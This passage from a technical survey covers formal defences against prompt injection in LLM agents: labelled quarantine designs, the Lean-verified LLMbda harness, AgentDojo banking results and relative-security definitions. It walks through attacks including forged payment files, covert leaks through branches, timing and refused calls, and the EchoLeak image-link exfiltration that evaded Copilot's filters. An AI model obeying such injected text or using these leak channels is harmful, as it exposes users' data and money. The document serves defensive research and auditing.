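| A boolean about a hotel | 2 | 1 |
| The judge's choice among three plans | 3 | 1.6 |
| One of the 63 hourly slots in the test calendar | 63 | 6.0 |
| Two scores for one product review | 121 | 6.9 |
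| One code region in a bug report | 2³² | 32 |

Ten code regions could carry 320 bits, enough for 40 characters of ordinary text. The bug fixer's safety therefore also depends on the privileged model using these values as file paths and line numbers rather than decoding them into a message.

A schema validator can enforce the limit. The schema lists the permitted fields, types and ranges, and the validator is ordinary code that checks every answer against it. Jacob and colleagues use model providers' structured-output features to enforce the limit. A separate validator in the interpreter lets an auditor check the result without trusting the provider's software. This validator should reject extra fields and rewrite each accepted answer in a standard form, because differences in spacing or field order can also carry information.

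The log should record each answer that crossed, the schema that applied and every refusal. An auditor can then verify the limit in four steps:

1. Calculate from the schema how many bits each answer could carry.
2. Run the validator again on the logged answers.
3. Add up the bits for all the answers in the task, including repeated questions.
4. Compare the privileged model's prompts with the log. Any text that came from neither a trusted source nor a logged answer must have arrived by another route.

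The third step gives the total for one run. To know the limit in advance, the auditor also needs a maximum number of questions per task. The calculation does not cover information carried by the timing of answers, or text passed to a tool in a variable. For example, Jacob and colleagues' calendar agent copies a free-text meeting description into the user's calendar without showing it to the privileged model.

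Whether a limit is low enough depends on what it protects. A 128-bit encryption key fits into 64 four-way answers, so a limit of 200 bits would not keep it secret. A small limit also makes testing easier. If only one boolean can cross, an inspector can run the agent with both values and see what it does, but no one could test all 2²⁰⁰ ways of sorting 100 emails into four categories.

### Valid values that are false

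A validator can check that an answer is a boolean, but not that it is correct. Kravchenko and colleagues point out that a hijacked model can still choose an incorrect value from the permitted set, so whoever deploys the system must decide separately whether to trust the value. Garby and colleagues' programming language requires the programmer to explicitly endorse such a value as trusted.

In the hotel example, a false statement on the page may be enough to change the answer from false to true, without any hidden instruction. The validator accepts the boolean, the policy allows the booking and the log records that one bit crossed, just as they would for an accurate page. The user pays for the wrong hotel even though the attacker has only selected a branch already in the user's request.

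A false bug report can likewise direct the bug fixer to working code. Every file number and line number would be valid, but the privileged model might damage the code while trying to repair it. Jacob and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks based on social media, which an attacker could mislead by posting many negative comments about a company. They acknowledge that their method does not prevent this.

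Developers can limit the damage by restricting what a small value is used for. For example, an untrusted boolean could determine which folder an email goes into, but not whether a payment is approved. Developers can also combine values from several independent sources, as the shopping agent does with its medians, or check the value against a record that the attacker cannot edit.

A fixed choice would help with Bob's document too. If the quarantined model had to pick the recipient from the user's 128 contacts, its answer would carry at most 7 bits and could never be a stranger's address. But Carol is a colleague and probably one of those contacts, so if she changes the notes to make the model pick her, the validator will accept her entry.

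## The LLMbda harness and its machine-checked proof

CaMeL's rules exist only as Python code, and the guarantee for FIDES covers one fixed agent loop. Garby and colleagues wanted a guarantee for every agent written in a given language, including agents that write and run their own code. They designed a small language, LLMbda (pronounced "L-L-Em-da"), and posted the first paper on it, *The LLMbda Calculus*, in February 2026. The July version describes a working harness (the program that surrounds a model and carries out its plans) and theorems about that harness with computer-checked proofs.

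### Conversations and labels

A calculus is a programming language reduced to the few constructs that a proof has to cover. LLMbda starts from the lambda calculus, in which programs consist of functions, and makes the conversation with the model part of the program's state. Four operations act on the conversation:

- `send` adds a prompt.
- `recv` obtains the model's reply, adds it to the conversation and parses it as data or as program code. If the reply is code, the interpreter runs it.
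- `fork` saves the conversation, runs a piece of the program and then restores the saved version.
- `clear` empties the conversation.

Every value has a label, which in the paper's simplest version is a set that may contain U for untrusted and S for secret. A trusted public value therefore has the empty label { }. A value computed from several others gets the union of their labels. The interpreter also keeps a label for the current point in the program, which records the conditions that led there, much as CaMeL's STRICT mode does.

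As in FIDES, the conversation has the combined label of everything the program has sent, and each reply gets that label. If the reply is code, everything the code computes gets the label too. The proofs therefore hold no matter what a hijacked model's reply contains.

With a label on the conversation, a branch that does not run can again leak a secret. Suppose a program adds "set x to true" to a public conversation only if a secret is true, and then asks the model for x. If the secret is false, the conversation stays public and the model's answer reveals the secret. LLMbda's "no high upgrade" rule stops the program before it sends the message.

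Tools enforce their policies with `assert`, which stops the program unless a value's label is in a permitted set. An email tool could use it to require a trusted subject line.

### Quarantine as a short program

CaMeL and FIDES have the quarantined model built in as a fixed component. In LLMbda a programmer can write it as a short function, which looks like this in Python-like notation:

```
def quarantine(question):
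    fork:
        clear()
        answer = query(question)    # send, then recv
        return answer
```

To find Bob's address, the question would include the text of the meeting notes, which has the label {U}. The function then works as follows:

1. `fork` saves the main conversation, whose label is { }.
2. `clear` empties the working copy, so the model sees nothing of the main conversation.
3. The program sends the question, and the temporary conversation's label becomes {U}.
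4. The model's reply becomes a value with the label {U}.
5. The fork ends, and the interpreter restores the main conversation with its label { }.

If a programmer forgets the fork, the main conversation and everything the model writes afterward become untrusted. Tools that require trusted arguments then won't run. The agent fails at its task, but the author of the notes gains no control over those tools. An inspector can therefore focus on the labels that data sources attach and the assertions inside the tools.

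Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, build the same kind of quarantine in Haskell, using an existing library for information-flow control. In their system, ELBA, the model that reads untrusted content may keep its tools because each tool checks labels before it acts. A test based only on whether the quarantined model has tools would wrongly reject this design.

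Garby and colleagues demonstrate the labels with an agent that must send Bob a meeting reminder. A postscript injected into Bob's email asks for a cancellation instead. An ordinary tool-calling agent sent the cancellation. A CaMeL-style agent wrote its program before reading the email, with fixed text for the subject and body, and used a quarantined query only to find Bob's address. The email tool requires a trusted subject and body, so nothing in the email can change them. The tool does not check the recipient, whose label is {U}, so an attacker could still redirect the reminder.

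### Comparing probabilities instead of runs

Garby and colleagues' main theorem is termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference (TIPNI). It concerns an observer at level *m*, who sees only values whose labels lie within *m*. An observer at level {U} sees everything public, like an attacker who receives the agent's emails. An observer at level {S} sees everything trusted, so at that level the theorem shows that untrusted content cannot influence trusted results.

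Take two programs with their conversations, *e*₀ and *e*₁, that look the same to this observer. Let *P*₀(*r*) and *P*₁(*r*) be the probabilities that they finish with a result that the observer sees as *r*. TIPNI states that

*e*₀ ~ₘ *e*₁ ⟹ there is an ω with *P*₀(*r*) ≤ ω(*r*) and *P*₁(*r*) ≤ ω(*r*) for every *r*, and Σ ω(*r*) ≤ 1,

where ~ₘ means "looks the same at level *m*". In words, a single probability distribution must be large enough to cover both sets of outcomes.

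The theorem must be probabilistic because a language model's replies are partly random. Two runs of an agent on the same input can end differently, so a difference between two runs does not show that a secret influenced the result, and the theorem has to compare how likely each result is instead.

It also has to let a secret affect whether a run finishes, because "no high upgrade" causes this. A run that stops at a failed `assert` also counts as unfinished.

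For example, suppose an agent asks a model to flip a biased coin, and a secret balance affects the outcome as follows:

| Outcome | Balance above the threshold | Balance not above it | Smallest possible ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Tails | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Run does not finish | 0 | 0.2 | |

The last column adds up to 1, so these probabilities satisfy the theorem. If the chance of heads were 0.6 with a large balance and 0.4 with a small one, and every run finished, ω would have to be at least 0.6 for heads and 0.6 for tails. The total would be 1.2, so the program would violate TIPNI.

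Garby and colleagues first tried comparing only the runs that finish. That test would reject the program in the table, because heads make up 30% of finished runs in one case and 37.5% in the other, even though the secret affects only whether a run finishes.

If every run finishes, TIPNI requires the two distributions to be identical. Otherwise, the statistical distance between them is at most the average probability of not finishing. In the table, both the average and the distance are 0.1.

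This bound applies to one run, so repeated runs can still reveal more, as with CaMeL's retry loop.

### A proof that skips what the observer cannot see

To prove TIPNI, Garby and colleagues had to find a suitable ω for any two programs that look the same. They defined a second way of running programs, used only in the proof. It follows the normal rules until a label goes beyond what the observer may see. It then replaces that part of the computation with an empty value and continues.

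Let ω₀ and ω₁ be the probabilities of each visible result when the two programs run this way. Three facts complete the proof:

1. Skipping never makes a visible result less likely, because a skipped step cannot run forever or fail. So *P*₀ ≤ ω₀ and *P*₁ ≤ ω₁.
2. The two programs differ only in parts that the observer cannot see, and the second method skips those parts. So ω₀ = ω₁.
3. The probabilities in ω₀ add up to at most 1.

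The shared distribution ω₀ = ω₁ therefore covers both programs. Smith and Alpízar's 2011 proof obtained a similar distribution by deleting the secret parts of a program's text before running it. This would not work for an agent, because some of its code does not exist until a model writes it. Garby and colleagues instead skip steps during the run.

### Endorsing without releasing secrets

An agent that never trusts outside data cannot pay a bill whose account number is in a file. LLMbda's `endorse` operation lets a program relabel a value like the account number as trusted.

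Endorsement changes only the trust part of a label, so a secret password is still secret after a program endorses it. Endorsement has no effect inside a branch that untrusted data selected, or in code that a model writes in an untrusted conversation, because the result takes on the label of the current point in the program.

Endorsement exists to let untrusted data influence trusted results, so it necessarily breaks the guarantee about those results. Garby and colleagues' second theorem, *Insulated TIPNI*, shows that the guarantee about secrets survives. TIPNI still holds for an observer who sees every public value, trusted or not. Even if the attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs, and whichever of them the program endorses, secrets cannot influence public results except through whether the run finishes.

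An attacker could still exploit a chain of endorsements. If a program endorses untrusted text too early and then uses it to generate code, that code runs as trusted and can endorse further values. Garby and colleagues describe one wrapper that marks each endorsed value and refuses to endorse it again, and another that accepts only values from a short fixed list, as in FIDES's optional rule for small types. They have not yet proved exactly what these wrappers guarantee.

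Endorsements are also easy to audit, because each one appears explicitly in the program. A reviewer can list them and compare them with the user's request.

### What Lean has checked

Lean is a programming language and proof checker. Garby and colleagues used it to write LLMbda's rules, its interpreter and the proofs about both, and Lean checked every step of the proofs. To their knowledge, LLMbda is the first harness with machine-checked proofs about the program that calls the model.

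Proving that the interpreter follows the rules was difficult because the model's replies are random. Garby and colleagues treat the replies as a table written in advance, with one entry for each possible conversation at each point where the program calls the model. Given the table, the interpreter is a deterministic function. Their third theorem shows that if the entries are drawn at random with the model's probabilities, the interpreter's results have exactly the probabilities that the rules specify.

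*PerMIT* (2026), a paper on protecting an agent's stored memory with theorems checked in Lean, notes that such a check does not prove that the mathematical model matches the deployed harness. For LLMbda, an auditor has to examine four assumptions separately.

The third theorem assumes that each model reply is drawn independently from a distribution that depends only on the current conversation. A provider that carried memory between requests would break this assumption, because text from a quarantined conversation could then influence the main one without any label recording it.

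Lean checks that the interpreter applies the tool labels and assertions it receives, but people must choose them. In the test agent for AgentDojo's banking tasks, the policy for sending money requires a trusted recipient but not a trusted amount. The policy for scheduling a payment requires a trusted amount but, as the paper lists it, not a trusted recipient. A plan could then schedule a payment to an account number from a stranger's file without endorsing anything, and this would not violate any theorem. The paper's list mentions an untrusted label only for file contents, so an auditor should also ask how the tools label transaction descriptions, which other people can write.

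The theorems do not limit how many values a plan may endorse. If the privileged model endorses everything it reads, the checks on trust have no effect.

The proofs don't cover the function that contacts the model over the network, or the Python program that copies AgentDojo's simulated bank account into LLMbda and copies the results back. Garby and colleagues list this as a limitation, because LLMbda treats all data sources as part of the program. In a real bank, the proofs also wouldn't cover the code that turns the result into actual payments.

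### Practising on an invented bank account

The test agent is called Randori, after the free sparring practised in Japanese martial arts. It uses practice runs to avoid the leaks through CaMeL's retries:

1. The privileged model writes a plan from the user's request and the descriptions of the tools.
2. The interpreter runs the plan on an invented bank account. Tools that would change something do nothing, and every file contains the same placeholder text.
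3. If the plan fails, the model receives the error message and tries again. The message cannot contain an attacker's text, because the run used no real data.
4. The model writes a final version, which the interpreter runs once on the real account.

The model writes any endorsements into this final version before the agent reads real data. A mistake that appears only with real data ends the task, and practice runs do not reveal when a plan will violate a label policy.

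Randori's instructions also state that the bank is a simulation with no real money, because models often refused to write payment code without this statement. A real bank could not truthfully use the same instructions, so its agent might complete fewer tasks.

### The banking results

Garby and colleagues used AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and paired each with 9 attacks. They ran everything three times, which gives 48 runs without attacks and 432 with attacks for each model. They also reran CaMeL with and without its policy checks.

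The 144 pairs of tasks and attacks fall into two categories. In Category A (97 pairs), the attack needs a tool call or file read that the plan for the user's task would not normally contain. For example, an attack might try to send money when the user only wants a summary of recent transactions. In Category B (47 pairs), the plan already contains steps that could carry out the attack.

| Agent and model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Category A attacks resisted | Category B attacks resisted |
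|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | 36/48 | 281/432 | 291/291 | 139/141 |
| Randori, Qwen3.7-plus | 36/48 | 274/432 | 291/291 | 141/141 |
| Randori, MiMo-v2.5 | 31/48 | 257/432 | 291/291 | 141/141 |
| Randori without endorsement, Qwen3.7-plus | 30/48 | 260/432 | 291/291 | 141/141 |
| Randori without endorsement, MiMo-v2.5 | 26/48 | 243/432 | 291/291 | 141/141 |
| CaMeL without policies, GPT-5.2 | 32/48 | 96/135 | 98/99 | 141/141 |
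| CaMeL without policies, MiMo-v2.5 | 34/48 | 104/144 | 240/241 | 138/141 |
| CaMeL with policies, GPT-5.2 | 18/48 | 70/233 | 97/97 | 134/134 |
| CaMeL with policies, MiMo-v2.5 | 18/48 | 148/357 | 216/216 | 141/141 |

Many of the attacked CaMeL runs did not finish, so its totals under attack are smaller.

With only 16 tasks, the 95% confidence intervals are wide. For GPT-5.2 without attacks, they are about 56% to 94% for Randori, 43% to 90% for CaMeL without policies and 11% to 64% for CaMeL with them. The difference between 36 and 32 completed runs could easily be due to chance. The gap between Randori and CaMeL with policies is clearer under attack, at 65% versus 30%.

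Endorsement explains only part of that gap. With MiMo-v2.5, Randori completed 31 tasks with endorsement and 26 without it, compared with 18 for CaMeL with policies. Randori uses only some of CaMeL's policies, in a less strict form, which probably explains some of the remaining difference. The experiment does not show how many tasks Randori would complete under CaMeL's full policies.

CaMeL did much better in its designers' own tests on the whole benchmark. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Independent reruns are expensive, partly because, as *Agent-Sentry* (2026) explains, researchers have to run CaMeL live and cannot test it on recordings of another agent's actions.

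Zhou and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, which involve a workplace chat service. With policies on, CaMeL completed about half as many tasks as ELBA. Garby and colleagues cite earlier figures in which the Zhou team's own system completed 15 tasks without policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL with policies completed 7.

### How little the attacks test the labels

Across its three models, Randori with endorsement resisted 1,294 of 1,296 attacks. Two-thirds of the attacks were in Category A, where writing the plan before reading untrusted content is usually enough to stop an attack, with or without label checks. Even in Category B, CaMeL without policies resisted every attack with GPT-5.2 and all but three with MiMo-v2.5. Stopping the benchmark's attacks therefore rarely requires label checks.

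Zhou and colleagues found the same on the Slack tasks. With policies off, all four of their models resisted all 105 attacks in both CaMeL and ELBA. They then simulated a successful injection in ELBA by putting the attacker's text in place of the instructions given to the model that reads the content. Up to 42% of these attacks succeeded without policies, and none succeeded with policies on in 735 runs per model.

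This second test gives an inspector better evidence about isolation, because the result does not depend on whether the model detects the attack. It also shows that the policies reduce the number of tasks completed. With Claude Opus 4.7, ELBA completed 351 of the 735 tasks with policies on and 523 with them off.

### When the user asks the agent to obey a file

Both of Randori's failures were GPT-5.2 runs of the same task and attack. The user asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment it describes. The attacker replaces the file's contents with a different payment request. The plan endorses the payment details, and the money goes to the attacker.

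The agent did what the user asked, based on the file's contents. As with Bob's real and false addresses, a landlord's genuine bill and a forged one get the same label and follow the same path through the plan. A check can block the theft only by forbidding the endorsement, which would also stop the user from paying the landlord. For this reason, Garby and colleagues call such cases the semantic limit of information-flow defenses. To tell the two files apart, the agent would have to judge their contents.

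Labels that record who could edit a file, as in FIDES, can sometimes help, because a policy could then accept a bill that only the landlord could have written. The policy still could not detect a false amount that the landlord entered.

The benchmark makes the problem harder than necessary. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a similar AgentDojo task in which the agent must pay a bill from December 2023, but the injected text overwrites the bill. No agent can then complete the user's task, and it can at best stop and report a problem.

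*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) argues that the user's task and the system's policies limit what an agent may do on instructions from an authorized source, such as a file the user asked it to use. For example, a request to pay a bill authorizes one payment, but not a password change requested in the bill. A plan can enforce this limit by including a payment step and no password step.

This protection disappears if the request has no limits. In one banking task, the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs without policies, CaMeL's privileged model wrote a plan with a branch for every tool, so the file's author could choose what the agent did. Garby and colleagues had placed these attacks in Category A because they assumed the necessary tool calls would never appear in the plan. The plan still came only from the user's request, so it met Peters-Gill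 and colleagues' definition of control-flow integrity. An inspector therefore has to check the plan's branches as well as its origin.

The argument about the two bills is a better reason to believe in the limit than the benchmark results Garby and colleagues cite, because it applies to any system whose labels do not distinguish the two files. They note that four independent systems left the same kinds of attack unresolved, but all four results come from the same benchmark, and the failures do not all come from the same task. The false payment file accounts for failures in Randori and CaMeL. The failure that CaMeL shares with FIDES and the Scala-based system comes from a different task, in which AgentDojo counts an attack as successful if the agent merely quotes a hotel review.

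Two failures in 1,296 runs are also weak evidence of how often this problem would arise in practice. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require this and include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that tells the buyer to log in first. CaMeL completed far fewer tasks there. An agent like Randori, which also fixes its plan in advance, would probably have the same difficulty unless its plans gave the content it reads more control over its next steps.

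## Judging an agent against one that never obeys injected text

The LLMbda proofs establish noninterference, so a programmer has to endorse every untrusted value that a trusted result depends on. In November 2026, Dongol, of the University of Surrey, published two papers that use a different standard. They compare the agent with a hypothetical one that carries out the same plan but never obeys instructions hidden in what it reads. If the real agent can leak or do something that the hypothetical one cannot, prompt injection is the cause.

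### Why noninterference rejects useful agents

Noninterference rules out the calendar assistant from the first section, because its replies to meeting requests depend on private data. The usual fix is declassification, a written policy listing what a program may reveal. Dongol objects that someone would have to write this policy for each task, and that it describes what the agent may release rather than what an injection adds. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a framework for measuring injection and leakage, defines noninterference "with permitted leakage", which also requires someone to specify what is permitted.

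A simpler rule, failing any agent that obeys an injected instruction, would also be too strict. Suppose an attacker sends an email ordering the assistant to send the user's free hours, and the assistant complies. The attacker has learned only what a genuine meeting request would have revealed.

### The reference agent

The idea of comparing two systems comes from processor security. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks exploited this to steal data. *Relative security* (Derrick, Dongol and Edmonds, 2025) compares what a program can leak on such a processor with what it can leak without this optimization.

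Dongol applies the comparison to agents whose plan is fixed before they read any untrusted content. The reference agent runs the same plan under the same monitor, but its model treats untrusted content only as data. The real agent is relatively secure if all its leaks also occur in the reference agent.

For a run *r*, let Sec(*r*) be the secrets, Act(*r*) the content that the attacker supplied and Obs(*r*) what the attacker saw. Two runs leak if the attacker supplied the same content but saw different things:

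leak(*r*₁, *r*₂) means Act(*r*₁) = Act(*r*₂) and Obs(*r*₁) ≠ Obs(*r*₂).

The agent is relatively secure if, for every two of its runs *r*₁ and *r*₂,

leak(*r*₁, *r*₂) ⟹ there are reference runs *v*₁ and *v*₂ with leak(*v*₁, *v*₂), Sec(*v*₁) = Sec(*r*₁) and Sec(*v*₂) = Sec(*r*₂).

Each reference run must start with the same memory and trusted inputs as the run it is compared with, but the attacker may send different content in the reference run. The calendar assistant passes because a genuine meeting request makes the reference agent reveal the same free hours. The assistant fails if it also holds a password reset code and an injection makes it send that code, because no email makes the reference agent send it.

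The plan therefore replaces a release policy. If an inspector can show that the plan on its own reveals at most the free hours, and the agent is relatively secure, then injected emails cannot make the agent reveal more.

Dongol illustrates a weakness in this definition with guessing. Suppose an agent tells anyone who asks whether a guessed four-digit code is right, and an injection makes it send the code itself. The agent counts as relatively secure because an attacker can distinguish any two codes through the reference by guessing one of them. But the injection reveals in one message what could otherwise take 9,999 guesses. A stricter version, uniform relative security, requires the reference's input to depend only on what the attacker sent, not on the secret. The agent fails this version, so an inspector should ask which version a proof establishes.

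### Withdrawing tools before the first read

Suppose an agent looks up the user's account number, reads an email and shows the user a summary. It also has a tool for fetching web pages, which the plan never uses. An injected instruction could make it fetch the attacker's page with the account number in the address. The reference agent never fetches anything, so this agent fails the comparison.

A fence prevents this by having the monitor withdraw every tool an injection could call the moment the agent reads untrusted content. Dongol proved that a fence makes every plan relatively secure if each injection is a single tool call, the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, and the agent never gets the tools back. Withdrawing the tools after the read is too late, because the model may obey the injection in between.

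The fence also blocks legitimate calls. An agent cannot reply to an email it has read if the fence has withdrawn the sending tool. Relative security does not measure this loss, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and loses the tool too. Even a monitor that denies every call satisfies relative security, so an inspector has to measure task completion separately.

Adding or removing tools can also change the verdict. The summarizing agent is secure with only the inbox or only the web tool, but leaks with both. Removing a tool can even make a secure agent fail. If the plan deliberately emails the attacker a secret, an injected fetch that carries the same secret reveals nothing new. Once the monitor blocks the email, only the injected fetch reveals the secret, so the agent fails the check. An inspector therefore has to repeat the check after every change to the tools.

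### Three verdicts on the Dual LLM pattern

A fence does not help against an injection in the quarantined model because that model has no tools to withdraw. The injection can only change the model's answers, which the plan then uses. Dongol analyzes three agents with this design.

In the simplest case, the plan reads the user's private notes and an email from the attacker, gives both to the quarantined model, asks for a reply and sends that reply to the attacker. The reply depends only on the email if the quarantined model ignores injected text, but if the model obeys an injection, it quotes the notes in its reply and the plan sends them. The agent is therefore not relatively secure, even if no untrusted text reaches the privileged prompt, the quarantined model has no tools and every call goes through the monitor. An inspector should list every query that gives the quarantined model both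 secrets and untrusted content.

The next agent runs the same plan with labels like CaMeL's. The notes are private and the email is public, so the answer counts as private. The monitor blocks private values from being sent where the attacker could see them, so this agent is relatively secure however the quarantined model behaves. But the label is the same whether or not the reply quotes the notes, so the monitor blocks the honest reply too. Here the plan could avoid this by leaving the notes out of the query, since an honest reply does not need them.

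The last agent keeps the labels, but its plan now branches on the quarantined model's answer. It sends the attacker the number 1 in one branch and 0 in the other. Both numbers are public constants, so every call passes the label check. However, injected text can make the answer depend on the notes, and the choice of branch then reveals one bit about them. The agent fails because the reference agent's answer depends only on the email and never reveals this bit. This result does not cover CaMeL's STRICT mode.

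### What the attacker can see

These verdicts assume that the attacker cannot see refused calls. If an error message or public log shows the contents of a refused call, the labeled agent leaks too, because the attacker can read the reply that the monitor stopped. Showing only the name of the refused tool is harmless in this case, because the monitor refuses the same tool whatever the notes contain.

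In other cases, the tool's name can reveal private information. In another of Dongol's examples, a private setting determines whether the agent may use an internal tool, and an injection makes the agent try to use it. Anyone who sees that the monitor refused this tool learns the setting.

Timing can also reveal a secret. If the user approves a reply and the monitor then allows the next email whatever it contains, an injected email with private data can go out first and use up the approval, so the monitor blocks the reply. Limiting the approval to the reply's exact text prevents this, but an injected email still goes out if the private data in it happens to be identical to the approved reply. That email arrives one step early, so an attacker who can time it learns that the two match.

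Reading a web page can also leak information. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) considers an attacker who runs a website and records which of the site's addresses an agent requests, how often, in what order and when. If an injection made the agent read one page when a secret is 0 and another when it is 1, this attacker would learn the secret. The monitor therefore has to control reads as well as calls.

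### Seven assumptions to inspect

The table lists the seven assumptions behind Dongol's theorems and adds checks that follow from each of them.

| Assumption | What to inspect | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution: ordinary code runs the plan, and the model cannot skip or change its steps | The code that selects and runs each step | The log shows steps missing or out of order compared with the stored plan |
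| Complete mediation: no tool call or untrusted read bypasses the monitor, which handles requests one by one | Network access, stored passwords, built-in browsers and parallel calls | A mail server or bank records a call that is missing from the monitor's log |
| Mediated reads: untrusted content reaches the model only after the monitor allows the read | Automatic retrieval and anything the agent loads in advance | A prompt contains an email before the monitor's decision to allow it |
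| Silent denials: a refusal has no effect that the attacker can see | Error messages, automatic replies, usage counters and public logs | A test account outside the organization can tell a refusal from no request |
| Limited observation: the attacker cannot see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps | The program that displays replies, including images and link previews | An outside server receives a request when the user opens a reply |
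| Fresh sessions: a new session clears everything the model kept from untrusted content | Stored memories, summaries and caches | A harmless marker phrase from one session appears in a prompt in the next |
| Trusted channels: the attacker cannot write to any source of trusted inputs | Write permissions for calendars, contacts and files | An outsider's calendar invitation appears in the agent's data as a trusted value |

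Some of these checks need records from outside the agent's own log. A call that bypasses the monitor may be recorded only by the service that received it, and a visible refusal may appear only in the attacker's inbox.

A test harness can also satisfy assumptions that the product does not. AgentDojo's harness checks and carries out every call, which gives the agent complete mediation and mediated reads. The same agent may lose both when a company adds a browser or an automatic search of the user's mail.

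### From a disproof to a test

To prove that an agent is not relatively secure, Dongol gives two secrets, one attacker input and an observation that differs between the two runs, and shows that the reference cannot leak the same pair. Each disproof can therefore serve as a test. For the branching agent, an inspector could proceed as follows:

1. Prepare two sets of private notes that differ in one yes-or-no fact.
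2. Run the agent once with each set and give it the same email both times.
3. Replace the quarantined model with a small program that answers 1 or 0 according to that fact. This simulates an injection that has succeeded.
4. Record everything that reaches the outside address.
5. If the records differ, check whether the plan could produce the difference without an injection.

Here the outside address receives 1 in one run and 0 in the other. An honest answer would depend only on the email, so without an injection both runs would send the same number. In most of Dongol's examples the final check is also short, because the plan never sends the secret and takes the same steps whatever its value.

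Like Zhou and colleagues' simulated injections, this test does not depend on a particular attack working. Tests with real injections need more care, because an attack can fail either because the model did not reveal the secret or because the design kept the secret from the model. *AgentSecBench* distinguishes these cases by recording whether the secret was still visible to the model after a defense.

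Two runs can also differ for unrelated reasons. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, ran seven agents on a benchmark of 400 attacks and changed only Python's hash seed, a number that can affect the order in which a program lists items. Changing the seed altered up to 17% of an agent's results, because it determined where the attacker's tool appeared in the list of tools. Runs with the same seed on the same server gave identical results.

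An inspector should therefore keep the seed, tool order and server fixed, and first repeat a run with the same secret. If the repeat differs, one pair of runs is not enough. Bounite and Iklassov describe an attack that succeeds 50% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. Two runs from different conditions then disagree 50% of the time, as often as two runs under the first condition, so the difference shows only in the success rates over many runs.

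A difference that the reference cannot reproduce proves a leak. A test without any difference covers only those two secrets and that one input.

The inspector must also record how many messages arrive. Dongol's definition for an attacker who sees messages but not their timing compares only runs in which the same number of messages reach the attacker between reads. If an injection triggers an extra message for one secret but not the other, the definition does not compare the two runs, even though a real recipient could easily tell them apart.

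### Four invoices

Relative security covers only what an agent reveals, so an agent can satisfy it while making an injected payment that reveals nothing new. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) extends the comparison to what an agent does. An agent has relative integrity if an attacker can cause only sequences of actions that the reference agent could also have carried out.

In Dongol's main example, a user asks the agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. The plan makes one payment, to the payee and for the amount stated in the invoice. The agent obeys whatever instruction the invoice contains:

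| Instruction in the invoice | What the agent does | Could the reference do the same? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pays the stated payee | Yes | Accepted |
| Change the payee to Mallory | Makes one payment to Mallory | Yes, if the invoice names Mallory as payee | Accepted |
| Also pay Mallory £1,000 | Makes two payments | No, the plan pays only once | Rejected |
| Delete Bob's email afterwards | Pays and deletes an email | No, the plan deletes nothing | Rejected |

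The changed payee passes because the attacker could have got the same result without the instruction, by sending an honest-looking invoice with Mallory's name in the payee field.

The theft of Bob's document passes for the same reason. If Carol puts her own address in the notes, the reference agent will send her the document too. The theft also passes relative security, because Carol learns nothing that the reference would not have sent her. Both comparisons measure only what obedience to hidden instructions adds, so they miss attacks that work through false statements.

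The formal definition uses a list, TE(*r*), of the trusted inputs and the actions in a run *r*, in the order they occur. The condition applies to every run for which there is another run of the agent with the same trusted inputs but a different list. For each such run *r*,

there is a reference run *v* with TE(*v*) = TE(*r*),

and *v* must start with the same memory and trusted inputs as *r*. Again, the attacker may send the reference different content.

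The order matters because an injection could delay a payment until after the user has cancelled it. The requirement of another run excludes ordinary bugs, which the attacker did not cause. For example, an agent that always pays both Bob and Mallory, whatever the invoice says, is faulty but does not violate relative integrity by doing so.

Dongol applies the test to a banking task from AgentDojo, in which a bill asks the agent to pay the attacker as well. The extra payment reveals nothing beyond what the attacker wrote, so the agent passes relative security. It fails relative integrity because the plan contains one payment command, which can run only once, but the agent pays twice.

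An inspector can also look for a breach by counting the calls in a log. If the plan allows at most one payment and the log shows two, the second payment is evidence of a breach once the inspector has ruled out a retry. Running the agent again with a harmless bill can show that the original bill's contents caused the extra payment.

A fence would stop both the attacker's payment and the genuine one. Allowing payments only to the user's known billers would let the genuine payment through, but an injection could still make the agent pay one of them twice.

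### EchoLeak

The dual-LLM agent without labels has relative integrity but not relative security. The reply that quotes the private notes doesn't violate relative integrity, because it is a single email sent at the point where the plan sends one anyway. The reference agent could send the same words in answer to an email that already contained them.

Dongol finds the same pattern in EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. The security company Aim Labs discovered it in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how it worked:

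1. An outsider sent an employee an email with hidden instructions, worded so that Microsoft's injection filter did not recognize them.
2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot's answer included a link to an image, with private data in the link's address. The link had a form that Microsoft's output filter missed.
4. The employee's program loaded the image automatically. Its security settings blocked unknown websites, but the link went through an approved Microsoft Teams service, which passed the request on to the attacker's server.

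The employee did not have to click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published it in June, and there was no evidence that criminals had used it.

In Dongol's model, the same email makes the agent request different image addresses for different private data. The reference agent would request the same address each time, so relative security fails. Relative integrity holds because the plan copies images from emails into its answers, and an honest email could contain an image link with the private data already in its address. If the plan allowed only text in answers, the image request would be an extra action and relative integrity would fail too.

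The integrity verdict is therefore not very reassuring. An attacker could write that honest email only if they already knew the data. Relative integrity allows this because it requires only that some input would produce the same action, whether or not the attacker could have known what to write. An auditor who checked only for unplanned actions would have missed both this leak and the quoted notes.

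The attack also shows why the assumption of limited observation matters. If an inspector treats the run as over once the answer is displayed, the analysis omits the image request. Dongol includes the request as a tool call, so the monitor can control it. A fence that blocks image loading after the first untrusted read fixes the model, but it also blocks images from honest emails.

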